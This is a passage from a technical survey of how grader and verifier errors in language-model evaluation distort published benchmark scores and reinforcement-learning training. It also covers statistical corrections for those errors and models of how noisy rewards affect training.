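The two Qwen2.5 judges rejected about as many correct answers as the rules did. The small R1-based judge rejected more than three times as many, and Huang and colleagues suggest that small models can overthink simple cases. Math-Verify accepted most of the answers that this judge wrongly rejected, so combining the two lowered the false-negative rate to about 4%. Combining Math-Verify with general-verifier, a generative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the best result.

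The trained verifier's prompt included the question, while the general judges' prompts contained only the two answers. Including a question that asks for an angle could help a judge treat 45° and π/4 as equal, so training may not explain all of the verifier's advantage.

### Accuracy when a program decides the truth

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the judges, and a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters answered questions from eight datasets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting, either as a single word or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.6% of its one-word verdicts.

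Reasoning made judges more accurate in some subjects but not in others. Of the 13 judges that could run with or without reasoning, 8 were more accurate without it on mathematics and 8 were more accurate with it on general reasoning questions. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether judges lean towards accepting or rejecting answers. The labels make this even harder to determine, because a program assigned them. It extracted each response's final answer and compared it with the reference, using numerical or symbolic rules for mathematics and the option label for multiple choice. If the program wrongly rejects a correct answer, for example by failing to match 12/36 with 1/3, a judge's decision to accept that answer counts as a false positive.

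If the program rejected 5% of correct answers and most responses were correct, a perfect judge would appear to be wrong nearly 5% of the time. The top judges scored between 92% and 97% on mathematics, so some of their recorded errors may actually be the program's mistakes.

The top judges scored lower, between 76% and 80%, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most likely continuation of a text. This is surprising, because the judges had the reference and only needed to check which option each response gave. Either the judges partly answered the question themselves, or the program misread some of the responses. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the need for common sense, which fits the first explanation.

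### Exceptions to the rule of thumb

Researchers often summarise results like these by saying that rules reject correct answers and judges accept wrong ones. The claim about rules holds well for rule-based checkers on real mathematics answers. These checkers can also accept wrong answers, as in Xin's example of 10,001 passing for 10,000, but they rarely did so in Huang and colleagues' data.

Rules for grading code tend to err the other way, because a program that runs a few tests accepts any code that passes them, including code that fails on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the original tests of MBPP, a programming benchmark, accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the longer tests had rejected some correct code.

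The second half of the rule is less reliable. On Skywork-OR1, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 12% of correct answers, and its precision implies that it accepted only 3% to 4% of wrong ones. The small R1-based judge rejected 22% to 28% of correct answers, depending on the dataset. Even the lenient judge that Cai and colleagues tested rejected more correct responses than rule-based grading did. GPT-4.1 leaned clearly towards rejection on VerifierBench, although it had to answer without reasoning there.

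Gupta and Joshi also report that a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers made the wrong responses in that test by altering correct ones, and altered responses may be easier to reject than mistakes a model makes on its own.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it. This explains the cases above better than dividing graders into rule-based and model-based ones. A checker that requires a particular form rejects correct answers in other forms, and a checker that tests only part of what makes an answer correct accepts wrong answers that pass that part. An LLM judge can make either kind of error, depending on its prompt, whether it has the reference, and the kind of wrong answers it grades.

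### Errors that occur together

A grader's errors on the same problem are unlikely to be independent when every correct response has the same awkward answer. If the grader rejects one of these responses, it will probably reject others. The counts from Xu and colleagues suggest that errors do cluster by problem. Their 87,000 false negatives fall on 40,000 problems, an average of about 2.2 of the four responses to each affected problem. If the same number of errors had fallen at random on a million responses, they would have affected about 75,000 problems.

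Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for grading failures across eight rollouts to the same question. Here it is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between questions. They note that the difficulty of the question may explain part of it. The correlation determines how many independent verdicts a group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

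Eight rollouts for the same question, with a correlation of 0.53, are worth 8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent rollouts. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9. Someone estimating a grader's error rate should therefore label responses to many questions instead of many responses to a few.

Correlation also changes which groups the errors fall in. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers on average, and a policy answers correctly in all eight rollouts. The table compares independent errors with errors from the beta-binomial, a common statistical model in which each question has its own error rate.

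| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts all eight | 43% of groups | 77% of groups |
| Grader rejects all eight | 1 in 100 million | 2% of groups |

When the grader's errors are correlated, most groups get the right rewards, but in some groups every correct answer gets zero, so those questions add nothing to GRPO training. Averaging over more questions makes the estimate steadier whether or not the errors are correlated, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the grader still rejects 10% of correct answers.

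Majority votes have the same weakness when judges share errors. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges amount to only about two effective votes. If that figure comes from the formula above, the correlation between judges is about 0.44.

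Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from their five best judges, and voting added only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. If three judges were each 89% accurate and made independent errors, a majority vote would be about 97% accurate. All five judges came from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, so every jury had at least two members from one family. Debate, in which judges criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own, lowered accuracy in every setup they tried.

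Errors in the labels may account for some of this correlation. When the program that assigns the labels gets one wrong, all the judges that grade the answer correctly appear to make the same mistake, and taking a vote among them cannot fix it. When several judges agree with each other but not with the label, that is a reason to have a person check the label.

Rules and judges also share errors, although they work differently. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 7.5% of all correct answers in the data of Huang and colleagues, but about half of those that Math-Verify had already rejected. If the two graders' errors had been independent within each dataset, the hybrid would have missed about 0.6% of correct answers. It missed 4.2%, about seven times as many, though still fewer than either grader missed alone.

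## Re-graded evaluations: how grader errors change published scores

A published score is the share of answers that the grader accepted, which may differ from the share that were correct. Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The grader accepts 810 of the correct answers and 2 of the 100 wrong ones. The published score is 81.2%, nearly nine points below the true 90%.

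For any true score, the same count is

measured score = true score × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true score) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the true score gives the formula from the first section:

measured score = false-positive rate + J × true score

Here J is 0.88. With this grader, the expected score is 2% for a model that gets everything wrong and 90% for a model that gets everything right, which is the highest expected score any model can have.

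The two kinds of error cancel when the true score equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of both error rates, here 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. The grader overstates scores below that point and understates scores above it. The point is much higher for a lenient judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and so overstates every true score below 75%.

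### When the ranking changes

If a grader has the same error rates for every model and J is positive, its scores rank the models correctly in expectation. The order can change when the error rates differ between models, even if the grader never accepts a wrong answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers rejected | 5% | 14% |
| Measured score | 76% | 72.2% |

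Model B scores nearly four points lower even though it is actually four points better. It would score higher only if the grader rejected fewer than 9.5% of its correct answers. Rejection rates of 5% and 14% are realistic, since Huang and colleagues measured both for the Qwen-Math checker, although the two rates came from different datasets rather than different models.

Differences in answer format produced much larger changes on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's mathematics checker with Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard problems. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Alibaba's Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek's, which means the old checker had missed nearly two-thirds of the DeepSeek answers that Math-Verify accepted.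 DeepSeek's models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old checker couldn't read.

NVIDIA's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics, and some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard, though the top four stayed the same. The leaderboard presented the mathematics result as a measure of mathematical ability, and for that purpose the old ranking was badly wrong, even if the old scores could be called fair because the prompt contained five worked examples that all ended with the required sentence.

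The 4.66 points are the difference between two grading programs, not the old one's total error, because Hugging Face had no human labels for these answers. Math-Verify also rejects some correct answers, and its verdicts depend on its configuration. It rarely accepted wrong mathematics answers in Huang and colleagues' data, so the true scores were probably even higher than the ones it gave.

Two graders that produce the same ranking can both be wrong. *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced a benchmark of olympiad problems and a trained verifier, Omni-Judge. The paper reports that Omni-Judge ranked the tested models in the same order as GPT-4o did, but it treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. If both graders reject the same awkward forms of answer, their shared ranking will penalise models that use those forms. Omni-MATH 2 is a later version of the benchmark, cleaned and filtered. *Precise but Uncoupled*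 (2026), a study of models that review each other's work, uses 4,181 of its problems, all with final answers suited to automatic grading. Cleaning the problems can remove errors in the reference answers, but it doesn't correct a judge's mistakes.

### Exact match and a reversed comparison

Grader errors can also make a worse method look better, even when both methods use the same answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* for methods that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be correct. Two models answered questions from three factual question-answering datasets and gave a probability that each answer was right. Two annotators labelled 180 test answers, and a third settled their disagreements. Of these answers, 141 had a usable label, with 115 correct and 26 wrong, and most of the other 39 were refusals to answer.

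Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. It gave a score of 67 ÷ 141, or 47.5%, although the true accuracy was 115 ÷ 141, or 81.6%. The rejected answers included paraphrases, answers missing from the list of references, and answers to questions whose references were partly wrong. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Its score would be 98 ÷ 141, or 69.5%, which is 12 points below the true accuracy.

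Feng and colleagues then compared the models' stated confidence with adjusted versions of it. They used exact-match labels both to fit the adjustment rules and to choose among them. The best-scoring rule usually mapped the model's stated probability to a new one, but sometimes it gave every answer the same probability. They measured each rule by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

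In the study, exact match marked one correct answer wrong. The model had stated a confidence of 1.00, which the adjustment lowered to 0.72. An error like this can reverse the comparison, because the lower confidence scores better even though the answer was right.

| | Confidence | Squared error, human label | Squared error, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
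| Adjusted confidence | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

The human label favours the stated confidence, while exact match favours the adjusted one. In general, a grading error shifts the comparison in proportion to the difference between the two confidences:

shift in the Brier difference = −2 × average of [(confidence A − confidence B) × (grader's label − true label)]

Answers on which the two rules give the same confidence don't affect the comparison. Exact match erred only by rejecting correct answers, so each error favoured whichever rule was less confident, and the errors added up. Over the 141 answers, the adjusted rules scored 0.239 better than the stated confidence under exact match, but 0.103 worse under human labels.

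A developer who chose the adjusted rules would have a system that withheld too many correct answers. If it showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would show 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than with the stated confidence, while screening out only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The effect was weaker when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 255 new questions. Stated confidence again came out ahead under human labels, but by only 0.017, and the 95% interval included zero. The reversal in the first experiment is well supported, but its size may not carry over to other questions.

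### Correcting a score

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true score:

true score = (measured score − false-positive rate) ÷ J

For the grader with error rates of 2% and 10%, a measured 81.2% gives (0.812 − 0.02) ÷ 0.88, or the true 90%. A measured 95% would give 106%, so unless sampling error explains the excess, the assumed error rates must be wrong for that model. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

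In practice, someone has to estimate the error rates from a sample of responses with human labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + t² × r(1 − r) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the measured score from n graded responses, and t is the corrected score. The false-positive rate f and false-negative rate r are estimated from m₀ wrong and m₁ correct labelled responses, respectively. The first term is the benchmark's ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from not knowing the error rates exactly. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. When J is 0.3, the standard error is more than three times what the numerator alone would give.

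The next table shows the formula's results for 1,000 graded responses and a separate random sample of 200 with human labels. The margins are approximate 95% margins. The last column uses only the human labels and gives the share of the 200 labelled responses that are correct.

| True score | Measured score | Margin of measured score | Margin after correction | Margin from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
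| 50% | 46.0% | ±3.1 points | ±5.1 points | ±6.9 points |
| 90% | 81.2% | ±2.4 points | ±5.3 points | ±4.2 points |

At a true score of 90%, the uncorrected score has a narrow margin of error but is off by 8.8 points, so its interval excludes the true score. Correction removes the bias but more than doubles the margin. The labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected score, even though the grader has judged five times as many responses. Most of the added uncertainty comes from estimating how often the grader rejects correct answers, which matters more for a strong model because more of its answers are correct.

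Lee and colleagues calculate that, with unlimited automatic verdicts and a true score of 50%, a judge with equal error rates must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the labels alone. At true scores near 0% or 100%, the judge must be even more accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, met the requirement for any true score. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points wide. It did meet the requirement on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

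Other methods combine the labels and the grader more efficiently. One of them, PPI++, starts with the score from the human labels and adjusts it:

estimate = score from labels + λ × (measured score on all responses − measured score on labelled responses)

The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the grader is uninformative, λ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares such methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction and finds them more precise for correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

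The older correction is practical because the labelled responses don't have to come from the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid when the labelled sample and the test responses have different shares of correct answers, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on both. Researchers could then label one set of responses and reuse it for every model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It relied on a similar assumption about error rates when it applied those estimated from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 pairs.

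If a researcher reused model A's labels to correct both models' scores, applying A's 5% false-negative rate to each, A's score would become 80% and B's 76%. A would still wrongly lead, by slightly more than before.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals where they matter most.

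| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and using the same error rates for both models more than doubled the error. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the better model ahead but overestimated its lead. Biology is an extreme case, because these J values are far below those of the best graders with a reference. In mathematics, J differed less between the models, at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but shared error rates still made the result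 worse.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing labels between models, and reporting the difference in J with its uncertainty. This matters most when one model is much stronger than the other.

### Experts re-grade frontier models in physics

Experts can also read the answers that a grader rejected and find out why. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, for six benchmarks of physics problems with definite final answers. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for CMT-Benchmark, CritPt and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam).

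On four of the benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed according to the original grader. The model had up to five attempts at each question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics, and one on the other two. The students read the question, the reference and one rejected response. If the question was defective or the reference was wrong, they recorded a benchmark error, whatever else had gone wrong. Otherwise, they recorded a grader error if the response was correct and a model error if it was wrong.

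| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections (4.8%) were due to model errors. Nearly all the grader errors were on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based checkers. PHYBench's checker counts the edits needed to turn one expression into another, and it gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the reference was the equivalent √6P/18. PRISM-Physics's checker rejected a four-part answer that matched the reference in every part. If all 26 answers it accepted were correct, it rejected 48 of 74 correct answers to sound questions, a false-negative rate of 65%. Huang and colleagues measured much lower rates,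 5% to 22%, for rule-based checkers on mathematics.

Most of the flaws in HLE-Physics were in the questions and references. One reference gave −√2 where its own algebra leads to 2 − √2. A question in PRISM-Physics asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no distance, speed or timing data.

Ansari and colleagues removed the defective questions from these four benchmarks and, where possible, repaired those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. They then retested the models, using the same LLM judge procedure for all six benchmarks. The scores below are GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts, except the original CritPt score, which is averaged over five. The fourth column gives the score the model would get if it kept all the credit it originally earned and the only change were removing questions.

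| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Original score | From removals alone, at most | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 41.9% | 87.5% |

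On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions explains only about four points of the rise, and most of the rest must come from better grading. On HLE-Physics, the removals could explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 86 of the removed questions in the audit run. If those questions were defective, removing them is justified, but nobody looked for similar defects among the 104 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. Because the audit covered only rejected answers, it would also have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted, so it could find reasons to raise the score but not to lower it.

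The reviewers avoided this bias by checking questions regardless of how the model had answered them, covering every question in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt. They found defects in 30 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 CritPt questions. The CMT-Benchmark score rose by 26 points after the review. This is the clearest evidence about faulty materials, because the team used the same grader before and after the review and removed only one question.

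CritPt is harder to interpret. Its official references are secret, so the reviewers derived their own. Even before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they checked, against the published 32.3% on all 70. The choice of questions can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed the other 14. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which could include the grader, the references and the tools available to the model. Their separate effects can't be determined from the data. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate correction by Anthropic. Its experts revised 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

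Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed about the cause of 56. In 34 of these, one reviewer chose a benchmark error and the other a grader error, so both thought the model was not clearly to blame. The other 22 disagreements were about whether the model was at fault. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, at most 34 of the 250 rejections would have counted as model errors, so the overall finding doesn't depend on how the team settled these cases. But reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have led some of them to the same mistake.

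The ranking on PHYBench also changed. Correction raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 46.5% to 89.9%, Claude Fable 5's from 39.5% to 87.6%, and GPT-5.6-Sol's from 26.5% to 90.2%. On 87 questions, the remaining differences are too small to rank the models, so the original 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol probably came mostly from how the two models wrote their answers.

### Why errors matter most near the top

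False negatives affect only correct answers, so as a model improves, they become more common and real failures become rarer. With error rates of 2% and 10%, the mix of failures changes as follows.

| True score | Measured score | Measured failures per 1,000 | Of these, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 540 | 50 (9%) |
| 90% | 81.2% | 188 | 90 (48%) |
| 98% | 88.2% | 118 | 98 (83%) |

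A model whose true accuracy rises from 90% to 98% has eliminated four-fifths of its mistakes, but its measured failures drop by only about 37%. The published scores would make its progress seem to be slowing down. Someone who studied the improved model's recorded failures to find out what it still couldn't do would mostly be reading correct answers that had been marked wrong.

Faulty references and test suites have the same effect. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks. In each one, a model has to fix a reported fault in existing software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. After the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each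 of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Some tests required details the task description never mentioned. One imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features the description had left out. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model often failed them. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that solved everything except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

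Models can score above this ceiling because they had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required and the correct software release in which it was introduced. A higher score near the ceiling can therefore come from memorizing the benchmark rather than from better programming.

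Benchmarks written for the strongest models also contain errors. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The effect on scores depends on the error, since a wrong reference answer lowers a model's score only if the model's answer was correct.

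OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Both reviews found some tests that were too strict and others that were too weak, letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

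The best models already passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score 72.6% on those alone, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% come from broken tasks. Using the engineers' figure, the minimum is 14.4 points. Some of those passes may be complete solutions that happened to meet an unstated requirement, and others may be incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were weak.

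## What the mathematics predicts when rewards are wrong at random

In training, the verdicts on each batch of responses change the model that writes the next batch, so the effect of grader errors can build up over thousands of updates. Several groups have worked out this effect mathematically. They mostly assume that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is actually correct, not on the question or the wording.

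### Why the signal shrinks by J

Under this assumption, a correct response earns an average reward of one minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong response earns the false-positive rate. If a share s of the rollouts is correct, the average reward in the group follows the same formula as a measured score:

average reward = false-positive rate + J × s

Subtracting this average from the two expected rewards gives the average advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

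correct response: J × (1 − s)

wrong response: −J × s

With a perfect grader, the two advantages would be 1 − s and −s. The false-positive rate raises the expected reward of every response by the same amount, so it cancels as a separate term and affects the advantages only through J, which scales both.

Suppose that half the rollouts are wrong, the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%, so J is 0.70. Correct responses earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.10, so the group average is 0.45. The average advantages are +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.50 and −0.50 for a perfect grader. In a real group, the average includes the rollout being scored. Cai and colleagues show that this multiplies the expected update by a further factor of 1 − 1/K for a group of K rollouts, or 7/8 for eight rollouts, with or without grader errors.

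Individual updates can still be wrong, as when a checker rejected 12/36 and training discouraged a sound solution. But if errors are random, correct responses receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so over many groups the updates favor correct responses. Random errors do weaken the signal, while the noise stays about the same. In the example, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.497, against 0.5 for a perfect grader. Matching the perfect grader's signal-to-noise ratio would take roughly 1/J² times as many rollouts, or about twice as many in this case.

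### A model of a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the share of wrong responses to one question through training. They include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses becomes

advantage gap = J ÷ standard deviation of the reward

In the example, the gap is 0.70 ÷ 0.497 = 1.41, compared with 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 for a perfect grader. The next table applies the same error rates to questions of different difficulty.

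| Share of rollouts correct | Gap, perfect grader | Gap with errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.73 | 0.17 |

The loss is greatest when the policy is nearly always right. With a perfect grader, a rare failure counts heavily because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is tiny when almost every response is correct. If the grader also rejects a fifth of the correct responses, the rewards vary more and the failure loses that extra weight.

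In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong responses, p, changes at each step by

change in p = −learning rate × advantage gap × p² × (1 − p)²

The other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which accuracy changes. If J is above zero, wrong responses become rarer and accuracy approaches 100%. If J is zero, accuracy only drifts at random. If J is below zero, wrong responses become more common and accuracy falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate", because grading errors slow learning without changing where it ends.

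The model also implies that a question the policy never answers correctly stays unsolved even with a perfect grader, since training has no correct response to reinforce. If the policy has several correct ways to answer, training concentrates on the one that was most common at the start. Grader errors change how quickly this happens, but not which way of answering training favors.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training with an imperfect grader takes about 1/J times as many steps as training with a perfect one, which is twice as many for a J of 0.5 and 1.4 times as many for a J of 0.70. Solving their equation with the error rates above gives a larger increase, which grows with the accuracy required.

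| Wrong responses fall from 50% to | Steps needed, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 times |
| 1% | 3.3 times |
| 0.1% | 9.2 times |

With a fixed budget, a slower rate therefore means a lower final score, even if both runs would eventually reach the same accuracy.

The late slowdown comes from false negatives. If the grader never rejects a correct response, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With any false negatives, the share falls in proportion to 1/t.

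For hard questions, the order reverses. Two graders can each have a J of 0.3 while making only one kind of error, the first by rejecting 70% of correct responses and the second by accepting 70% of wrong ones. On a question that the policy gets right 12.8% of the time, the advantage gap is 1.56 with the first grader and 0.68 with the second. In Rad and colleagues' runs, which started from that average accuracy, the grader with only false negatives did better. They treat this as support for the late-stage law, but that law predicts the opposite.

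### How a penalty can change the end point

Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. This KL penalty is a weight β times a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from the original model's. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal puts that balance at a lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues derive such an end point.

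El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors strictly lower final accuracy when training uses a KL penalty. The two papers are consistent because the "rate, not fate" result applies to training without the penalty.

The proof doesn't establish how much lower the final accuracy is. For an original model that is right half the time and the same error rates of 10% and 20%, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 82% when β is 1, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect grader. When β is 0.1, the two accuracies differ by less than one in a million. Cai and colleagues trained with a β of 0.001. The formula assumes that every update finds the best possible policy. Because real updates don't, a run is much more likely to end early because its budget runs out than because it reaches this limit.

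### The backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to correct for known error rates. The backward correction converts each reward into an estimate of the true one:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 15%, J is 0.80. An accepted response gets (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.80 = 1.1875, and a rejected one gets −0.05 ÷ 0.80 = −0.0625. The averages are then

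correct responses: 0.85 × 1.1875 + 0.15 × (−0.0625) = 1

wrong responses: 0.05 × 1.1875 + 0.95 × (−0.0625) = 0

The correction makes the average right but can't identify which verdicts were wrong. A correct response that the grader rejected still gets −0.0625.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update from an accepted response by that rate, here 0.15, and the update from a rejected one by that rate minus one, here −0.85. For correct responses, these weights average 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0. For wrong ones, they average −0.80, or −J. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

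Both corrections add little, because if errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction. The forward weight is the reward minus a constant (0.85 in this example). Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one, so a policy can't make all of them more likely at once. The backward correction also subtracts a constant, then multiplies the update by 1/J. This increases the signal and the randomness by the same factor, so it doesn't recover any information the grader lost.

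GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. In the earlier group of four, the grader accepted only A, and the advantages were +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the others. Replacing A's reward with 1.1875 and the others' with −0.0625, then standardising again, gives the same advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after this step. Their backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the other rollouts, and their forward version subtracts nothing. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

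Their corrected runs also skip the standardisation, so they differ from ordinary GRPO in more than the correction. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardisation would separate the two effects. A constant rescaling of the gradient alone may matter little in their experiments, because AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels it.

### Estimating the error rates

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected responses to TinyV, the small judge that Xu and colleagues built. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses. TinyV re-grades 40 of the 400 rejected ones and accepts 10, which implies about 100 false negatives in total. The estimated rate is 100 ÷ (600 + 100), or about 14%. The training program smooths this estimate over successive steps, so the estimate can follow changes in the policy.

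The method assumes that every response the checker accepted is correct and that TinyV is right about the rest. The first assumption is nearly true for rule-based checkers on mathematics. The backward correction also needs the false-positive rate, which someone has to measure on labelled responses or by using a second grader on accepted ones.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates before training. They set aside 20% of the training questions, change the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and count the grader's errors. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gives 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. Their bound puts the estimate of J within 0.108 of its true value, with 95% confidence. For the two graders they tested on this set, 0.108 is 18% and 24% of J. The bound is cautious, and the ordinary sampling margin is less than half as wide.

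Neither figure includes the larger uncertainty of whether the altered answers are easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes.

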